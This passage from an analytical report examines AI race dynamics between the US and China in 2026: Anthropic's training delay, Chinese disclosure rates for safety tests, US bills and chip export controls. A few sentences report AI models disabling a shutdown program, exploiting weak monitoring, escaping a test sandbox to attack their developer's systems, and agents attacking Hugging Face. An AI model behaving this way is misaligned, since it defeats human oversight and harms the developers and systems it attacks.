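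A six-week delay is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic was also improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an estimate by METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, the company would still advance about 1.8 times as far over the year as it did in a year at the old pace. Progress doesn't have to stop, because the company can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

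Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. That delayed the release of a finished model, whereas the later six-week delay was to the start of training. The two aren't directly comparable, so the shorter delay doesn't by itself show that competition has made Anthropic less willing to wait.

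It is also hard to tell how much the new delay sets Anthropic back. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. A third wrote, without giving a source, that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its lead.

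Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay itself, but it doesn't support the idea that they immediately punish a company for being careful. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, so the announcement couldn't affect its IPO price.

### Support and criticism

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay. After the second essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed OpenAI among those who want to slow down. These responses are consistent with a race in which every company would prefer a slower pace if the others slowed down too, but they don't show that any company has changed its plans.

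Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. For example, the company already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

The training delay is some evidence against this, since Anthropic imposed it without waiting for its competitors. But Karpf's objection to the evaluators still applies. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement. An evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices for a fraction of an Anthropic salary may also hope to get a job there.

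Other critics thought the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the race either by making the open-weight models everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. Inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model make sense for closed models, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

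This would be a problem for Nvidia, which gives away its Nemotron models, and for Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model in December. It matters less for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose leading models are closed. In the overall conclusion, Leavy also gives little weight to the export controls in the same plan, which Amodei hoped would slow China down.

Chinese critics made the opposite complaint. According to Stan, the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and so would gain from restrictions on them.

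According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead also allows more caution, but if export controls doubled both the lead and the enmity between rivals, the leader would be no safer.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. In his view, Amodei would need to explain which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military dominance, which also requires factories, energy, engineers and allies.

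Mowshowitz is more concerned about Anthropic's general strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and market forces push others to copy them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Competition could make companies safer this way, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz adds that applicants may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit for Anthropic.

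Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best safety practices are far from adequate.

A commenter on LessWrong defends the strategy with an example. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of coming first, the overall chance is 70%, and it falls to 60% if Anthropic drops out. But the example assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others less careful. If its departure slowed the race enough to raise the chance of AI going well above 70%, Anthropic would do more good by leaving.

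### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of these specific models, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

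| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result available only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for the specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The third row is what remains after subtracting the other groups from the total.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as a release. An average of 95 releases per company only makes sense if the researchers counted different sizes and versions separately, and Alibaba alone has openly released more than 460 Qwen models. If 460 of those are among the 857 and none has a published result, counting them as one model would leave 398 releases and more than double the rate, to 7.8%. Combining other companies' model families would raise it further.

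The count also depends on the requirement that each result match a specific model. If a developer releases a model in six sizes, tests only the largest and publishes the result, one of the six counts as having a result. Testing only the largest may be reasonable if the others are weaker versions of it, but less so if the developer trained them differently.

Even so, few of these models had a published result at launch, when customers and other researchers would need it most. A low rate would be much less worrying among small, harmless models than among flagships, so a better measure would be the share of each company's most capable models that had a published result by launch.

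The review can't show how much testing Chinese companies do, because they may test models privately. When a company publishes no results for a model, outsiders can't tell whether it did well, did badly or was never tested.

Outsiders can test open-weight models themselves. A Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit weak monitoring, and act on deceptive instructions in long tasks. DeepSeek's controls improved during a period of intense competition, although they might have improved more without it.

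There seems to be no comparable rate for American developers, who have also released important models without safety reports. Longterm Wiki lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, as an example. OpenAI argued that it wasn't a frontier model and didn't need a separate report. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to both countries and count the many small open-weight models from Google, Meta and Nvidia. Without one, we can't conclude from the 3.6% figure that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones.

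It also can't show that competition caused the low rate. A company may publish no results because it is hurrying to beat a rival, because nobody requires it to publish them, or because its customers don't ask for them.

### New restrictions in China

Near the end of 2026, several Chinese developers became more cautious about releasing their most capable models. In early December, DeepSeek published a policy on the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy sets stricter requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

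MiniMax went further with its new flagship, M4, which has 2.7 trillion parameters. In testing, M4 broke modern encryption methods that had no publicly known weaknesses and found serious flaws in widely used software. It could also escape from a restricted test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company strengthened in response. MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version and will offer them only to a limited number of Chinese research institutions. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly added restrictions as well.

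These decisions are evidence against a simple race to the bottom. MiniMax has at least eight serious competitors at home but still released a less capable model than it could have. However, it had strong reasons of its own to be careful, since M4 could attack the company's infrastructure. A company that delays publishing a model's parameters can still use the model and sell access to it, so the delay may bring commercial benefits as well as safety ones. The delay also doesn't slow down the development of the next model.

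Liu Wei, a Chinese researcher quoted in the article, calls the tighter rules a sign of responsibility. Global Times uses them to contrast Chinese companies with Amodei, who had just said that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. The newspaper has an interest in drawing that contrast, but DeepSeek's policy and MiniMax's restrictions are specific enough for outsiders to check whether the companies follow them.

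### A DeepSeek researcher on being forced to race

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote with unusual frankness about the AI race in a blog post on September 13. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on chips, and expects AI to match or surpass him at this within six months to a year. He keeps working on AI because he believes other companies would build the same models and end his career even if he slowed down or sabotaged DeepSeek's training. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, as translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

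Liu's second reason is that he thinks everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, which Zhang calls abhorrent. Amodei similarly argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Each man thinks the danger of the other side winning justifies carrying on. *Racing to the Precipice* measures this attitude as "enmity".

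Zhang reports that readers in China's technology community overwhelmingly supported Liu, and that DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. The post and the response to it are good evidence of how one researcher feels and how widely others sympathize, but not of whether DeepSeek has shortened its safety tests. Liu's main worry is losing his own job, which could happen even if the models are perfectly safe.

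### Rivals at home and abroad

American companies' nearest rivals are other American companies. Amodei estimates that they are a few months apart and that Chinese developers are up to 6 to 12 months behind. By those figures, a company that delays a launch by two months risks losing its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one. The race to the top also works mainly through domestic competition, since it depends on employees and customers choosing between companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

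The policy clauses do not distinguish between domestic and foreign rivals. An American competitor is likely to end Anthropic's lead first. Under OpenAI's policy, a Chinese company could matter more even if it were months behind, because the clause depends on whether a rival's model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro might be such a model, given its strong results in simulated network attacks, but OpenAI would still have to show that the model met the policy's definition of high risk.

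China matters more in arguments about whether the industry can slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he has heard from many people in the AI industry who admit they aren't experts on China: America must slow down to avoid losing control of AI, it can't do so unless China does, China won't, and therefore America can't.

Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample to the second step, because the company slowed down without any promise from China. A six-week delay is possible when the nearest Chinese model is several months behind, but a two-year pause would be much longer than that lead. Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

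One LessWrong commenter suggests that American companies became more willing to slow down because new defenses against distillation had made Chinese developers fall behind. This would fit the theory that a larger lead allows more caution, but Amodei didn't give it as a reason. It also fits poorly with Moonshot's release of the much-improved K3.1 Pro about five weeks before he announced the delay.

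In China, too, much of the pressure comes from domestic rivals. Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) describes competition among the country's AI companies as brutal. Chinese developers also compete on more than model capability. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to constraints on the industry and to the government's priorities.

Liu's post shows both kinds of pressure. He names Anthropic and OpenAI when he writes about who should control advanced AI, but refers only to "other companies" when he explains why he can't slow down. Even if every American developer stopped, DeepSeek would still have to compete with Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax.

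## Has competition changed what the two governments require?

Politicians in Washington have used the race with China mostly to argue against safety rules for American developers and for tighter limits on chip exports. The Chinese government checks what AI services tell the public and pushes the rest of the economy to adopt them. In early December 2026, neither country had a national law specifically requiring developers to withhold a model because of what it could do.

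### The race argument in American policy

Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight and asked for a plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes the resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. That description fits most of the plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The plan told agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money. But it also asked CAISI to test leading models for national security risks and called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

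The United States had no federal AI safety law to repeal, so the debate moved to the states. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Supporters of a single national policy say that dozens of different state laws would slow American companies while China moves ahead.

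That argument did not persuade the Senate in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

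Also in June, Trump signed an order that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. Yet the same month, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law, since no law deals specifically with AI safety. So the government can stop a model quickly, but a law designed to control what leaves the country is a poor basis for routine testing or safety plans.

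### How both governments received the slowdown proposal

Dario Amodei published his call for slower progress on September 12, 2026, and Trump dismissed it the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump accepted that some guardrails were possible but didn't name any, and he suggested that winning would help with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails," as long as the United States didn't lose its edge over China. He proposed bringing the industry's leaders together to work out a plan.

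On September 14, Trump phoned in to a conference where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was speaking, and called the warnings "a hoax". Huang also thinks people exaggerate the risks. He has a financial interest in the matter, because Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if developers slowed down.

Trump refused because America was already ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead allows a developer to be careful. Trump wanted to protect the lead by going faster, which means that no lead would ever be big enough to give some of it up for safety.

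David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had a better objection. He told companies worried about their own unreleased models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because customers and victims could sue them over a damaging cyberattack. He also suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. Anthropic's training delay in November showed he was right that a company can slow down alone. But a company can't make its competitors wait, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had all indicated some support for a joint slowdown.

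Other governments were no more receptive. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment and that European governments said halting AI was not an option, though Amodei hadn't asked for a halt.

Trump said the plan would help China, and Beijing said it would hurt China. The plan would do both, because slower American development would let Chinese companies catch up, while tighter chip controls would hold them back. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

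### Safety bills in Congress

The most detailed House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced in July 2026 with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Obernolte said the bill would also keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Politicians who want safety rules therefore have to present them as helping the United States win the race, or at least not hindering it.

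After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

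Democrats won control of Congress in November and want action on AI when they take over, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to two Democratic colleagues that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for outside evaluation of models, rules to hold companies accountable and a select committee on AI, and he wants Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement. His letter never mentions China. His main arguments are about jobs, energy bills, water and the risk of a catastrophe, so at least some politicians now think AI safety can win votes without reference to the race with China.

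None of these proposals was law in early December. Bills expire if Congress doesn't pass them before the new session begins in January, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold up to 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strong safety law will need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

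### Chip export controls

Fear of China has produced more regulation of chips than of models. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Trump later loosened them. In 2026 the government was allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China case by case.

Congress wants to take some of that discretion away. The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signaled his support for the first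 time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Lawmakers often attach other legislation to the defense bill. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also contains acts on forests and water projects.

Under the new rule, China could keep buying H200s with the government's permission, but smugglers would still have a reason to sell it the much faster Blackwells. Blackwell's B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Huang admitted at a Senate hearing in early December that smugglers had taken Nvidia's powerful chips to China, the Associated Press reported.

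Beijing has condemned the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The controls don't require any American developer to be more careful. They could make caution easier by preserving America's lead, but only if the government or the companies are willing to use the lead for that purpose.

### Would safety rules cost America the race?

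In 2025, the American blogger Scott Alexander argued that the safety rules then under discussion would cost too little to affect America's race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an estimate that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years.

Alexander then estimates what laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would cost. Their most expensive requirement is to test whether a model could attack infrastructure or help build biological weapons. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he supposes that OpenAI would have to spend $25 million. He expects training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him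 that complexity, staff and delays could raise the true figure tenfold, to 1%. He adds another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

If training costs 2% more, a developer with ten times China's computing power can train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times. We can convert this into time if we assume, as Alexander does, that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years:

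time lost = (1 to 2 years) × log10(old advantage ÷ new advantage)

| Change | American advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | None |
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten rules add 10% each | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |
| America sells China advanced chips | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

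Alexander raises the third and fourth cases in case his estimate is badly wrong. The fourth comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China without smuggling and 10 times as much with it, but only about twice as much if the government allowed direct sales of advanced chips. Based on this projection, Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, of inconsistency for worrying about a 1% cost while supporting chip sales that would do far more damage to America's lead.

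He also thinks some safety rules could help America. Better security at data centers both keeps out Chinese spies and stops an AI system from escaping. Technology that tracks chips would make smuggling harder. A few light rules now might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher ones.

The best reply to Alexander is that his calculation measures money, when time may be scarcer. A law that imposed a six-week delay like Anthropic's could cost almost nothing and still use up much of a company's lead. In 2026, Chinese models lagged American ones by about three to eight months, well below his one to two years. With a shorter lag, his 2% matters even less, at about one or two days, but any fixed delay matters more.

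Making a company wait before releasing a model would be less harmful than making it wait before training one. The company could keep developing its next model, and Chinese rivals couldn't distill a model that nobody outside the company can use. But the company would lose sales, and a foreign competitor might win some of its customers.

The proposals of late 2026 also go further than any measure whose effects Alexander calculated. If America banned only recursive self-improvement, and the ban halved its rate of progress while China's stayed the same, a six-month American lead would be gone after a year. China would probably slow down somewhat too, because its developers learn a lot from American models, but there is no good estimate of how much it would slow.

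Alexander accepts that future rules could be strict enough to slow America substantially. He also concedes that some existing regulation could hurt, such as a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess yearly whether their AI discriminates. The law burdens thousands of small users rather than a few giant developers, and he thinks China is most likely to win on widespread use of AI.

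His argument therefore works well for the kind of law California has and for most of the FRONTIER Act, because audits and incident reports are very unlikely to decide the race. It doesn't settle whether America could limit the pace of its own AI development without losing the race if China didn't do the same.

### What Beijing requires

Chinese developers face more binding national rules than American developers do, but the rules mainly concern content. A company must assess a public chatbot's safety before filing it with the Cyberspace Administration. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to check, in five categories that include political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of those it should.

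These rules would catch a chatbot that spreads banned political views, but they aren't designed to find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack or evade its developer's control. Chinese law has no counterpart to the training compute thresholds set by the European Union (10^25 FLOP) and California (10^26 FLOP), so no duty applies just because a model is very capable or took a lot of computing to train. MiniMax restricted its M4 model after discovering that it could break encryption, but outsiders can't tell whether another company would have done the same. An agency that controls access to the Chinese market can also pressure a developer without any specific rule, and the public may never learn of it.

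China once seemed likely to pass a general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. The 2025 plan gave no reason, so the omission is only weak evidence that competition with America made Beijing more cautious about regulation. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, does commit the state, in general terms, to improving AI ethics rules and monitoring risks.

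China addresses extreme risks most directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The second version, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. A third followed in September 2026. The frameworks are guidance, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. But they may influence later standards, which in China often become the practical test for approval.

By contrast, the Chinese government sets numerical targets for AI adoption. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local officials therefore have a reason to get hospitals, factories and government offices using AI soon. There is no comparable target for how thoroughly developers test their best models.

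### Is China racing for the most capable AI?

The AI+ targets are the best evidence that Beijing cares more about wide use. They measure adoption, such as a factory installing a cheap model, rather than scores on mathematics tests. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping also told the Communist Party's leadership that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications.

Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls China's strategy "fast follow". He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, he writes, it will accept models one to two years behind America's, use smuggled chips and copied advances to keep the gap that small, and try to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. He infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because nobody who did could accept reaching it two years late.

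This inference is weaker than the evidence from the targets. Alexander says his account comes mostly from private conversations. A government that can't buy enough chips might also accept second place because it has no choice, whatever it believes. A good test would be whether Beijing, if it got many more chips, directed most of them to a single training run. That would make it look much more like a competitor for the most capable systems.

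Some Chinese companies do want the most capable AI. Alexander makes an exception for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who he thinks takes superintelligence seriously. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial superintelligence his company's long-term goal. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips would suit that ambition, though it could also be used to serve customers.

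If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, a modest American slowdown is less likely to give it a decisive advantage. But China's companies would still be a few months behind and could overtake the United States if it stopped for two years. The AI+ plan also has its own dangers, because a flawed model does more harm when most of a country's offices depend on it.

Chinese scientists and officials differ in their views of the race. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition between countries and compared AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence until the brakes work. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, had gone further in Beijing in March 2024. He and other Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without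 explicit human approval. Hickenlooper's possible ban on recursive self-improvement addresses much the same danger. The Chinese signatures show that the general idea, if not necessarily Amodei's version of it, isn't an American attempt to hold China back.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, disagrees with American developers about openness. At a discussion in Paris in February 2025, she defended open models, arguing that more people can find and fix their faults. She also regretted that political rivalry was preventing cooperation on risks. An American negotiator would find people in Beijing who want to cooperate on safety, though these views don't show what the government will do.

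### Talks and declarations

The two governments have agreed on one important limit. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't agree on any way to check that either country complies.

American and Chinese officials talked about AI again in July 2026. One subject was distillation, which Chinese officials defended as a standard technique, according to Reuters. If the two sides can't agree on whether a common practice is legitimate, they will find it harder to agree on secret training runs.

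Smaller groups have made more progress on written commitments. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, The Next Web reported. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The agreement is useful mainly because a warning from one signatory could help others prevent the same accident.

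Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The United States and China are both UN members, so his proposal could include them, unlike the Paris Call. However, Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to persuade two governments that have so far refused to bind themselves.

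### What each side would have to verify

An agreement to slow down is worth little if one side can cheat without the other noticing. What inspectors would need to see depends on the promise:

| Promise | What Washington would have to check | What Beijing would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Known Chinese data centers, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Every large site run by several private American companies |
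| Limits on recursive self-improvement | How DeepSeek, Moonshot and others use their own models in research | How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do the same |
| Safety tests before release | That tests happen before developers publish the weights, which they can't recall | That tests include powerful models companies keep private |

A limit on large training runs would be the easier of the first two to check, because the runs need huge buildings and a lot of electricity. Satellite images can show the buildings but not what the chips inside are computing. Even the estimate of computing power at Huawei's Horinger site is uncertain by a factor of about four.

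Washington would have to account for smuggled chips, which by one estimate together have more than 15 times the computing power of Horinger. Beijing would have to monitor faster machines. Colossus 2, for example, could repeat the training of Grok 4 in 17 days, so an inspector who visited monthly could miss the whole run.

Electronic tags that report a chip's location would help combat smuggling. The Chip Security Act, another export-control bill in Congress, would require them on advanced chips that American companies sell abroad. But the tags wouldn't cover the chips Huawei makes, and Beijing would have to trust a tracking system designed in America. The tags also wouldn't show what a chip is used for, since the same chip could switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model without leaving the building.

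Limits on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to verify, because the work can look like ordinary programming. Inspectors would need access to internal records, and probably to staff. Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic would provide similar access on a smaller scale, but an American company would be far more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors, who could learn its trade secrets. DeepSeek would be similarly reluctant to admit American inspectors. An international body could reduce the problem if both governments trusted its staff.

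A treaty might be unfair even if both sides obeyed it. Alexander points out that America is ahead in building models while China is still catching up in chips. If a treaty stopped both from training new models, China could keep improving its chips and be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. He suggests waiting until China has caught up, limiting its chip development too, or compensating America in some other way. Beijing would be unlikely to accept limits on its chip development while American export controls are already holding its chipmakers back.
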